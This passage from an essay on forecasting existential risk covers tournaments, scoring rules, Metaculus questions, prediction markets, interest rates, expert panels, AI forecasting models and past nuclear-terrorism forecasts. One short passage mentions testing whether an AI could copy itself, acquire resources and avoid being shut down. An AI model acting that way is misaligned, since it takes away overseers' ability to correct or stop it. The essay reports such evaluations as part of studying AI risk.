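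For questions with answers by 2024 or 2030, the organisers set money aside to pay for accuracy. They used a proper scoring rule, which rewards people for reporting what they believe. The Brier score is one example. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but reports *r*, the expected score is:

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

This is lowest when *r* equals *p*. Someone who believes 10% expects a score of 0.09 by saying so and 0.10 by saying 20%.

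The organisers also paid for persuasion. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash.

Rewards that depend on the outcome do not work for forecasts about 2100. Few people will work harder for ten dollars payable in 78 years, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a subject with "slow accuracy feedback", for which ordinary tournaments are badly suited. The organisers therefore added a reward that did not depend on the outcome.

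### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing skilled forecasters into two groups and paying each person for predicting the other group's median. The prize shrinks with the square of the distance from that median. Forecasters cannot see the other group's answers, so if they expect its members to be careful and well informed, their best strategy is to research the question and submit what such a person would conclude.

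The paper applies this reasoning to an imaginary game. Anna, Bob and Charlie must each predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if all three give the same number. They could answer zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. Any shared answer wins, so three lazy players could win by all saying zero. But if everyone knows that at least one player always does the modelling, the others can win only by doing it too.

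This solution assumes that careful people will arrive at the same number. They often disagree about extinction, and the reward can then encourage a forecaster to hide their disagreement. Someone who believes the risk is 0.1% but expects the other group's median to be 3% would score best by submitting 3%. Forecasters also have a reason to ignore evidence the other group won't have seen. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or 0.5%.

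To test reciprocal scoring, the researchers gave about 1,500 members of the public forecasting questions that would soon have answers. A third received no reward for accuracy, a third were paid for accurately predicting the outcomes, and a third were paid for accurately predicting what superforecasters would say. The last two groups were about equally accurate about the outcomes, and both did better than the first. This is good evidence for using reciprocal scoring where superforecasters have a record of being right, but they have no such record on extinction, so the method could reward people for predicting a shared mistake.

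Participants in the tournament gave their own estimates of the long-range risks and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Only these predictions earned a reward, but the medians people usually quote come from the participants' own estimates.

### Eight times more worried about AI

| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
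| Global catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% | 6 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction from causes outside human control | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

In the rows for AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that hazard. There were only about ten nuclear experts, so replacing one or two of them could have changed their median noticeably.

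Superforecasters thought nuclear war was the most likely cause of a global catastrophe, at 4%. A post by Rose Hadshar and the institute puts their medians at 2.1% for AI and 1.8% for pathogens (0.8% for engineered ones and 1% for natural ones). They ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, followed by nuclear war, and gave engineered pathogens only 0.01%. This ranking surprised some readers of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, because Ord had rated engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters rated them about a seventh as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Ord's estimates also included permanent collapse, but that alone can hardly explain such a large reversal.

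The last row of the table is evidence against explaining the gap by saying that experts exaggerate every risk. For asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards, where there is a long record, the two groups gave almost the same answer. That answer is also plausible, since the upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites for natural extinction comes to about 0.009% over the same period. Both groups could evidently give very low estimates when they had a base rate to start from.

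For the other hazards, people who gave high estimates for one tended to give high estimates for the rest. Someone worried about AI was usually also more worried than average about pathogens and nuclear weapons. Karger can think of good reasons for this, such as that AI might help people build biological weapons, or that governments might be equally bad at controlling every dangerous technology. But general optimism or pessimism would produce the same pattern, and he sees no way to tell from the forecasts alone which explanation is right.

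Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk from every hazard. Among superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure, the median for extinction from AI was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. This is not strong evidence for the low estimates, because predicting other people's answers doesn't require the same skill as predicting the future. People often assume that others think as they do, so a person with typical views will predict the group well without special insight, and the typical view in this tournament was that the risks were low.

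The disagreement mattered less when participants had to set priorities. Hadshar and the institute report that when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the different risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. But when Clancy examines whether faster scientific progress is worth the dangers it creates, he gets very different results depending on which group's forecasts he uses.

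### Why so few people changed their minds

Four months of argument had little effect, even on the most active participants. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

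Part of the change may have come from dropouts, since about 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters left. Suppose five experts start at 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, and the two most worried leave. The median falls from 6% to 3% although nobody has changed their mind. Karger doubts that the dropouts distorted the final medians much, because he thinks they would not have changed their forecasts much had they stayed. But he considers the dropouts a serious problem for measuring persuasion.

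Several participants blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a first forecast about pandemics, then waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details in the meantime. The same participant described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" whose notes often looked hastily written. Another wanted video calls instead of comment threads. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, found some excellent and compared others to ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In some exchanges, an expert cited Ord's estimates, a superforecaster replied that these were one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion went no further.

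The way people joined the tournament probably also widened the gap, though it is hard to say by how much. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But who chose not to join may also have narrowed the gap. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, and some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce them.

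Experts and superforecasters largely agreed about what AI would soon be able to do. The median expert expected advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster by 2060. Experts thought an AI would have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. They disagreed more about what would follow. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In the written discussions, participants with low estimates of the risk expected regulation and caution to keep dangerous systems out of use, and were more confident that researchers could make AI systems share human values.

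Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer another explanation. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no outcome will prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The overestimate does suggest a bias, but the pattern of forecasts is weaker evidence, because anyone who sincerely believed that AI would become dangerous in the 2050s would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

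### Eight weeks with 22 people

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study on AI alone in April and May 2023 to find out whether more effort would bring the sides together. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement. The participants were eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven domain experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and other people in effective altruism had recommended the concerned experts.

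For eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

| Median estimate | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
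| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI surpasses human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI has severe effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Many participants said the small changes in their estimates had not come from the arguments. Poor engagement is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement in this study, and it probably does not explain all of the disagreement in the tournament either.

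Participants also searched for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought there was about a 1% chance of this, and said that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. A finding that AI could not do these things would barely affect them. For their answers to be consistent, the estimate *x* they would hold in that case must satisfy:

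(0.01 × 1%) + (0.99 × *x*) = 0.1%

This gives *x* = 0.09%. The concerned group thought such abilities were much more likely to appear, so several more years without them would reassure the group.

For the median pair of participants, resolving one of the top cruxes would be expected to close 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap, or about 5%. The institute points out that no single question is likely to close much more, because people who expected one answer to settle their disagreement would already disagree less. However, the study measured the effect of each question separately, and several surprising answers in the same direction might move people further. Participants could also be wrong about how they would react.

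The last row of the table shows that the sceptics were not confident that advanced AI would turn out well. The severe effects include extinction, a large fall in population and very low wellbeing. If the annual risk of these were constant, the sceptics' 30% estimate over 1,000 years would imply a chance of about 2.7% by 2100, more than twenty times their estimate of existential catastrophe by then. They must therefore have expected most of the danger to come after 2100, or most of the severe outcomes to be less bad than an existential catastrophe.

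Much of the disagreement about timing came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of many large animals. This group was also more willing to rely on arguments with several theoretical steps. One reader of the study suggested that this may reflect the position they were defending more than their temperament, because people who predict a break with history need a theory of why it will happen, while sceptics can point to past events.

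### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasts had known outcomes. The total of 172 probably counts different dates as separate questions. The institute published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The questions covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

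Overall, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of the participants.

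On AI, both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters missed by more. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
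| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

For each of the four results, the experts gave a probability between 2 and 4 times the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, these ratios could be multiplied, and together the results would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the evidence is closer in strength to that from a single result.

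Climate technology, by contrast, progressed more slowly than either group expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect progress in their own field.

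Individual participants of either kind failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the first rule but not the second. The rules did well because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The results are weak evidence about the accuracy of extinction forecasts, because a rule that always predicts no change would put the risk at zero and be correct every year until humanity went extinct.

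Karger and Tetlock had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but so far the correlations between participants' scores and their estimates of the various risks have all been close to zero. Skill at forecasting two or three years ahead may have little to do with judging extinction risk, or 38 questions, many of them closely related, may be too few to distinguish skilled participants from lucky ones. The institute will have more evidence in 2030, when many further questions come due. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

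More recent results also suggest that forecasters underestimate AI. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who was more optimistic about progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

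These errors are about the speed of progress, and a forecaster who misjudges that can still be right about whether people will keep AI under control. But the two are connected. According to Hadshar and the institute, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100, to about 1%, when they assumed that AI would match or transform human work by 2070. Someone who trusts the superforecasters on everything except the pace of AI should therefore raise their estimate from roughly 0.2% or 0.4% towards 1%, which is still only a third of the experts' estimate.

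## Repeated panels, crowd platforms, markets and AI forecasters

The 2022 tournament ended a month before ChatGPT was released, so its forecasts do not reflect later developments in AI. Some newer sources update their estimates as events unfold. They range from a website where anyone can enter a forecast to a group of AI models that produces new forecasts every week.

### Metaculus

On the forecasting site Metaculus, users give probabilities for future events and receive scores once the answers are known. The site's main figure for each question, the Community Prediction, is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Suppose three people said 60% long ago and two said 10% this week. The ordinary median is 60%, but if each recent forecast counts double, the two 10% forecasts carry four-sevenths of the weight and the median falls to 10%.

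Metaculus leaves bot forecasts out of its Community Prediction unless a user asks for them. Until November 2024 it also calculated a version that gave more weight to forecasters with better records. On questions settled in 2021, the weighted version had a Brier score of 0.107, barely better than the Community Prediction's 0.108.

Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* works as a decomposition model with inputs from a crowd of forecasters. The first question is *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), and any fall of that size within five years counts. In October 2025, the combined forecast from 413 people was 33%. Separate questions then cover whether such a catastrophe would be due to AI, nuclear war, biotechnology, climate change or other risks. The last group covers whether each kind of catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity. The AI figures below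 date from June 2026, and most of the others from 2025.

| Cause | Chance that it causes the catastrophe | Forecasters | Chance of losing 95% of humanity if it does | Implied chance of that by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 25% | 468 | 30% | 2.5% |
| Biotechnology | 23% | 222 | 7% | 0.5% |
| Nuclear war | 22% | 272 | 5% | 0.4% |
| Other risks | 20.6% | 33 | 23.9% | 1.6% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% | 283 | 1% | 0.03% |
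| Natural pandemics | 9% | 77 | Not found | Not found |
| Nanotechnology | 2.5% | Not found | 49% | 0.4% |

Each entry in the last column is 33% multiplied by the two probabilities in the same row, and the entries add up to 5.4%. The probabilities of the causes add up to 112%, which can happen because different people answered each question. Scaling them down to add up to 100% lowers the 5.4% total to 4.8%.

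The 4.8% estimate is consistent with answers to a much more popular Metaculus question, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), on which about 1,800 forecasters gave a median of 1%. Losing 95% of humanity would still leave about 400 million people. On a further question, Metaculus users gave a 22% chance of extinction within 20 years if the population fell below that number, and 22% of 4.8% is 1.1%. The close match is probably partly luck, because only 44 people answered the further question.

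The inputs also change a great deal over time. Between about October 2024 and June 2026, the median on Tamay's question on AI catastrophes fell from 68% to 30%, and the chance that AI would be the cause fell from 37% to 25%. Combined with the 30% chance of a catastrophe forecast in 2024, the earlier figures gave a 7.5% chance that AI would kill at least 95% of humanity by 2100, three times the present figure. AI systems became much more capable over that period, so it is hard to think of news that would justify such a fall. Changes in who was forecasting seem a likelier explanation, since the number of people answering the question rose from 226 to 329.

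A median also hides a minority with much higher estimates. In 2024, 70 forecasters answered the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, where AGI means AI that matches people across most tasks. Their median was 1% and their mean was 13.2%.

Metaculus has a strong record on ordinary questions. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* reports that the Community Prediction scored in the 99.5th percentile of one large forecasting contest in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024. The extinction question lacks the incentive behind that record. An expected Brier score normally has one term for the event happening and one for its not happening. But nobody will be left to score the forecasts if humanity dies out, so for someone who believes the risk is *p* and reports *r*, only the second term remains:

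(1 − *p*)*r*²

This is lowest when *r* is zero, whatever *p* is, and the same is true under any ordinary scoring rule. Few of today's users will be around to collect points in 2100 anyway, so they have little incentive either to cheat or to forecast carefully.

### Betting on extinction

Traders in a prediction market have money at stake, which ought to make them more careful than people forecasting for points. But a market on extinction has a worse form of the Metaculus question's problem. A "yes" share would pay a dollar if humanity died out by 2100, but nobody would be left to collect it, so people would buy one only to resell it later to someone more worried about extinction.

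The owner of a "no" share does get paid, but has to wait 74 years. If a safe investment earns 4% a year, a dollar paid at the end of 2100 is worth 5.5 cents today. On an exchange that pays no interest on deposits, even someone certain that humanity will survive would therefore have no reason to pay more than 5.5 cents for a "no" share. The market could show a 90% chance of extinction without any sensible trader correcting it.

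Markets can also overprice rare events over short periods. Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening this year and the market price implies 2%. Buying "no" at 98 cents returns at most about 2%, less than the money would earn in the bank, so traders have little reason to correct the price. In a market with few traders, a single enthusiastic buyer can keep the price too high for months.

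One remedy is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by January 2030. This is a loan that the borrower repays only if the world survives, so the probability it implies depends on what an ordinary loan would have cost. Yudkowsky would break even with a 35% chance of catastrophe if he could have borrowed at 2% above inflation, and with a 6% chance if he could have borrowed at 5% above inflation. The lender must also trust the borrower to pay after 13 years, and someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment.

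Another proposal is to replace one long bet with a chain of short ones. Traders in 2026 bet on what the market price will be in 2030, traders in 2030 bet on the price in 2035, and so on. Everyone gets paid within a few years. But each group profits by guessing what the next group will think, and nobody compares the final price with the truth, so a shared mistake could pass down the chain.

A third approach asks survivors to judge the risk in retrospect. *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe…* is a small play-money market on a claim that AI would cause extinction or something worse before 2075. Its creator plans to poll philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any superintelligences in 2100, and to settle the market on the probability they think people should have given the claim. The price was 38%. One user asked what would happen if the creator died before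 2100. Even if someone else runs the poll, experts who know that humanity survived may struggle to judge fairly how dangerous the century looked at the start.

Markets work better for events that would come before a catastrophe, such as the warning signs in McCaslin and colleagues' forecasting questions, because traders can collect on those bets. Someone still has to judge how much each event changes the risk of extinction.

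### Interest rates

Bond markets are very large, and their investors already make long-range bets. In the 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should show whether investors expect AI to transform or destroy the world. "EMH" stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect the information available to investors.

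The argument starts from a standard equation for the real interest rate *r*:

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *p* + *θg*

Here *ρ* is ordinary impatience, *p* is the annual chance of extinction, *g* is the expected growth rate of consumption per person, and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. People have less reason to save if they expect to die soon or to be far richer soon, so borrowers must offer higher interest to attract their money. Rates should therefore rise whether investors expect a catastrophe or an economic boom.

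Long-term real rates in the United States were only about 1.5% in early 2023. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI within the next thirty years or so, or the market was badly wrong. In the second case, anyone who knew better could profit by borrowing cheaply or betting that rates would rise. These trades avoid the main fault of extinction markets, because a pessimist can borrow and spend while the world still exists. A trader who bets on higher rates can also collect as soon as other investors become alarmed.

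However, the method can detect only large and fairly near risks. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for the century, spread evenly and treated as all extinction, comes to 0.18% a year. That would raise rates by about 0.18 percentage points, and rates can easily move that much in a month for other reasons. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years, the lower limit Hubinger gave, would add about one percentage point. Long-term American real rates rose by roughly that much in the two years after the essay, but government borrowing and central bank policy could explain the rise equally well. Even if AI was the cause, investors may have expected faster growth rather than extinction.

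Critics also doubt that expecting AI always makes people save less. A worker who fears losing a job to AI may save more to own shares before wages fall, which would push rates down. A rich investor who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction may already be spending as much as they want to. Investors can also overlook a danger until very late. American share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, when Covid was already spreading outside China, and collapsed over the following weeks. Low rates are some evidence that people with a lot of money did not expect extinction soon, but much weaker evidence that they had studied the question.

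### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves on different topics. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked panelists how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years.

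Experts gave separate answers for two possible worlds in 2030. If progress is slow, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while if it is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The middle row of the table comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
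| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimated risk by 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, and the estimated risk by 2030 is more than twelve times as high. If a forecaster accepts all three estimates for 2100 (10% with rapid progress, 2% with slow progress and 5% overall) and assumes progress must be either rapid or slow, the implied chance of rapid progress is 37.5%. Anyone who considers rapid progress much more likely than that should start closer to 10% than to 5%.

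In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first. The median expert thought a smaller disaster more likely than not, giving a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 2% for a global catastrophe. Superforecasters put the chance of the smaller event at 70%, and the public put it at 35%.

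Experts also disagreed about how much of this century's risk of global catastrophe to attribute to AI. The median expert attributed 67% of the risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Those who gave high shares argued that AI would play some part in almost any disaster, so part of the disagreement is about what "caused by AI" means.

The panel's 5% is lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. Since the two projects chose their experts separately, the difference does not show that anyone became less worried. A panel could show this by asking the same people the same question again. It can also build a record of accuracy on questions that resolve sooner. For example, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the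 survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the models had already been released.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the institute launched a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by AI models. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models repeat their forecasts every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short explanation and a list of its main sources.

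The institute uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI ability. It allows one model per family and takes the median of the four forecasts. At launch, the models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

| Median forecast, 10 September 2026 | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
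|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

If we treat the medians as one set of beliefs, the annual risk from AI is 0.01% in the first year, about 0.14% for the rest of the decade, 0.29% between 2030 and 2050, and 0.14% after that.

The human experts' median forecasts for a catastrophe from any cause were 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, about half the models' medians. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the models' forecasts of 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100 were two to three times the experts' general forecasts, but close to the 5% and 10% that the experts gave for a world with rapid AI progress. The models' forecasts for AI may therefore be higher mainly because they assume faster AI progress.

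The models' forecasts for AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The median was 6%, so the other two forecasts were both between 4.5% and 7.5%, well above Opus 5's. With only four forecasts, replacing GPT-6 Astra with a model that agreed with Opus 5 would lower the median to between 3% and 3.75%, even if the actual risk had not changed. The institute will often replace models, because it always uses the highest-scoring ones. All four models also come from two companies, and in Lorenz and Fritz's simulated panels, copies of one model were much less independent than their roles suggested.

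The models also forecast how the risk depends on AI progress. Each predicts the highest score that any model will have on the capabilities index in six months, then estimates the risk again assuming faster or slower progress than it expects. The median prediction for March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take the median from 0.47% to about 0.67%. The human experts' factor for 2030 is much larger, but it compares two very different scenarios, while this one compares expected progress over six months with somewhat faster progress.

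### How good are AI forecasters?

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes an AI forecaster as usually a general-purpose model inside a program that leads it through a long research process. One founder told Alexander that such a system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months.

The public contests are better evidence, and they show rapid improvement. In July 2026 a model reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting skill. Parity here means the two are statistically indistinguishable (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). A year earlier de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

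Metaculus runs a separate contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, down from 1.25 in the spring and 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points, so the result also depends on which bots are selected.

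These results are a good reason to take the models as seriously as skilled people on questions about the next few months, but a much weaker reason to trust their forecasts about 2100. A model that matches superforecasters is at best as credible as they are, and their accuracy on near-term questions has so far been almost unrelated to their estimates of extinction risk. A model's advantages over a human panel are that it can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired and can take account of this week's news.

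The models' forecasts are also not independent of those of the people they might replace, because the models learned from text that includes Ord's table and years of argument about p(doom), and they can search the web for more. Their figures are higher than those of the institute's expert panel, so they evidently haven't just copied it, but a model could get a number like 6% by choosing a value between several published estimates. Some of what the models find will also be wrong. For example, the institute's own launch announcement attributes to Amodei a 25% estimate of human extinction, although his figure was for things going "really, really badly". Researchers could test the influence of published estimates by hiding them from the models and seeing whether the forecasts change.

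## Past forecasts of catastrophe compared with what happened

Researchers mostly score forecasters on questions that resolve within a few years. Some older forecasts of nuclear war, terrorism, famine and disease covered periods of ten or twenty years that have now ended.

### Nuclear war and nuclear terrorism

In December 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told a meeting of American scientists that if the arms race continued, some nuclear bombs would certainly go off within ten years, through accident, folly or madness. The race continued, and the world's stock of warheads rose from about 20,000 to about 38,000 by 1970, but there were no nuclear explosions apart from tests. The closest events were crashes of American bombers in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, when conventional explosives in their hydrogen bombs detonated and scattered plutonium. A decade without a nuclear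 explosion outside tests proved Snow wrong because he had called one certain, but it would not have disproved a forecast of 70%.

Other Cold War warnings are harder to score. In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. About seven did by the end of that decade, but he had not given a probability. In 1979 Lord Mountbatten, a former head of Britain's armed forces, said that the world stood on the brink of the final abyss, but he did not give a date or define the event.

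After the attacks of September 2001, several experts estimated the chance that terrorists would set off a nuclear bomb. The table lists estimates that Scouras collected in *Framing the Questions* and adds the probability each implied of ten years without an attack. Some of the estimates cover only attacks on the United States.

| Forecaster | Estimate | Implied chance of no attack in ten years |
|---|---|---|
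| Richard Garwin, 2007 | 10–20% a year | 11–35% |
| Graham Allison, 2004 | More likely than not within a decade | Under 50% |
| William Perry, 2004 | 50% within a decade | 50% |
| Matthew Bunn, 2007 | 29% within a decade | 71% |
| David Albright, 2005 | Under 1% within a decade | Over 99% |

No such attack has happened. This counts against the upper figure Garwin gave a congressional committee for the following year, because 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% over ten years (Arms Control Wonk, 2007). But the outcome favours Albright over Allison by only about two to one, so someone who thought them equally credible in 2004 should now put the chance that Allison's estimate was the better one at about one in three.

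### The Lugar survey

Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 security experts in late 2004 and early 2005. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005) reports the estimates of the 85 who replied.

| Attack somewhere in the world within ten years | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 20% | 29.2% |
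| Major biological attack by terrorists | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radioactive "dirty bomb" affecting much of a city | 40% | 39.8% |

None of these attacks had happened by 2024, according to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024). The chemical forecast was about attacks by terrorists. Sarin gas killed hundreds of people near Damascus in 2013, but most governments that investigated blamed the Syrian army.

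The record supports a weaker conclusion than that of Booker and colleagues, who say the experts predicted poorly. If the four risks were independent, the mean answers imply a 20% chance of ten years with no attack of any kind. Lugar thought the risks were related and put the combined probability at up to 70%, which leaves 30%. At either probability, a decade without an attack is not very surprising. If the same risks had applied to a second decade, the chance of two decades without an attack would be 4% or 9%, which is stronger evidence that the averages were too high.

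Booker and colleagues also argue that, given twenty years without attacks, most experts should not have given an answer above 10% for a five-year period. But if the true risk of one kind of attack were 15% every five years, there would still be a 52% chance of none in twenty years. In a calculation offered purely as an illustration, they started from the survey answers and updated on the absence of attacks. The mean ten-year estimate for a nuclear explosion fell only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

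The survey's forecasts of how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons are easier to judge.

| Period from 2005 | Median forecast of new nuclear states | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 | 1 |
| 10 years | 4 | 1 |
| 20 years | 6 | 1 |

The only new nuclear state was North Korea, which tested a bomb in 2006. Sixty of the 63 people who answered the twenty-year question expected at least two. Their errors may not be independent, because they may share a cause, such as an expectation that Iran would build a bomb and its neighbours would follow. These answers are still better evidence of exaggerated expectations than the absence of attacks is, because nearly everyone gave a number that was too high.

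Some answers may not have been real estimates. For a nuclear explosion within ten years, 13 people gave a probability between 50% and 59%, while only one gave a probability in the 40s and one in the 60s. Many of the 13 probably wrote 50% to mean they did not know. Scouras sees a similar pattern in the individual estimates, which tend to be near 1% or 50%.

Readers made the survey sound more definite than it was. In an appendix on how people cited the survey, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) list a news report with a headline about a "70 Percent Chance of a Nuclear Terrorist Act", although the 70% covered all four kinds of attack. In December 2009, Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that the five-year estimates could be valid only if 2010 were gruesome. But the mean answers implied a 39% chance of five years without any attack, again assuming independence.

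### Famine in the 1970s

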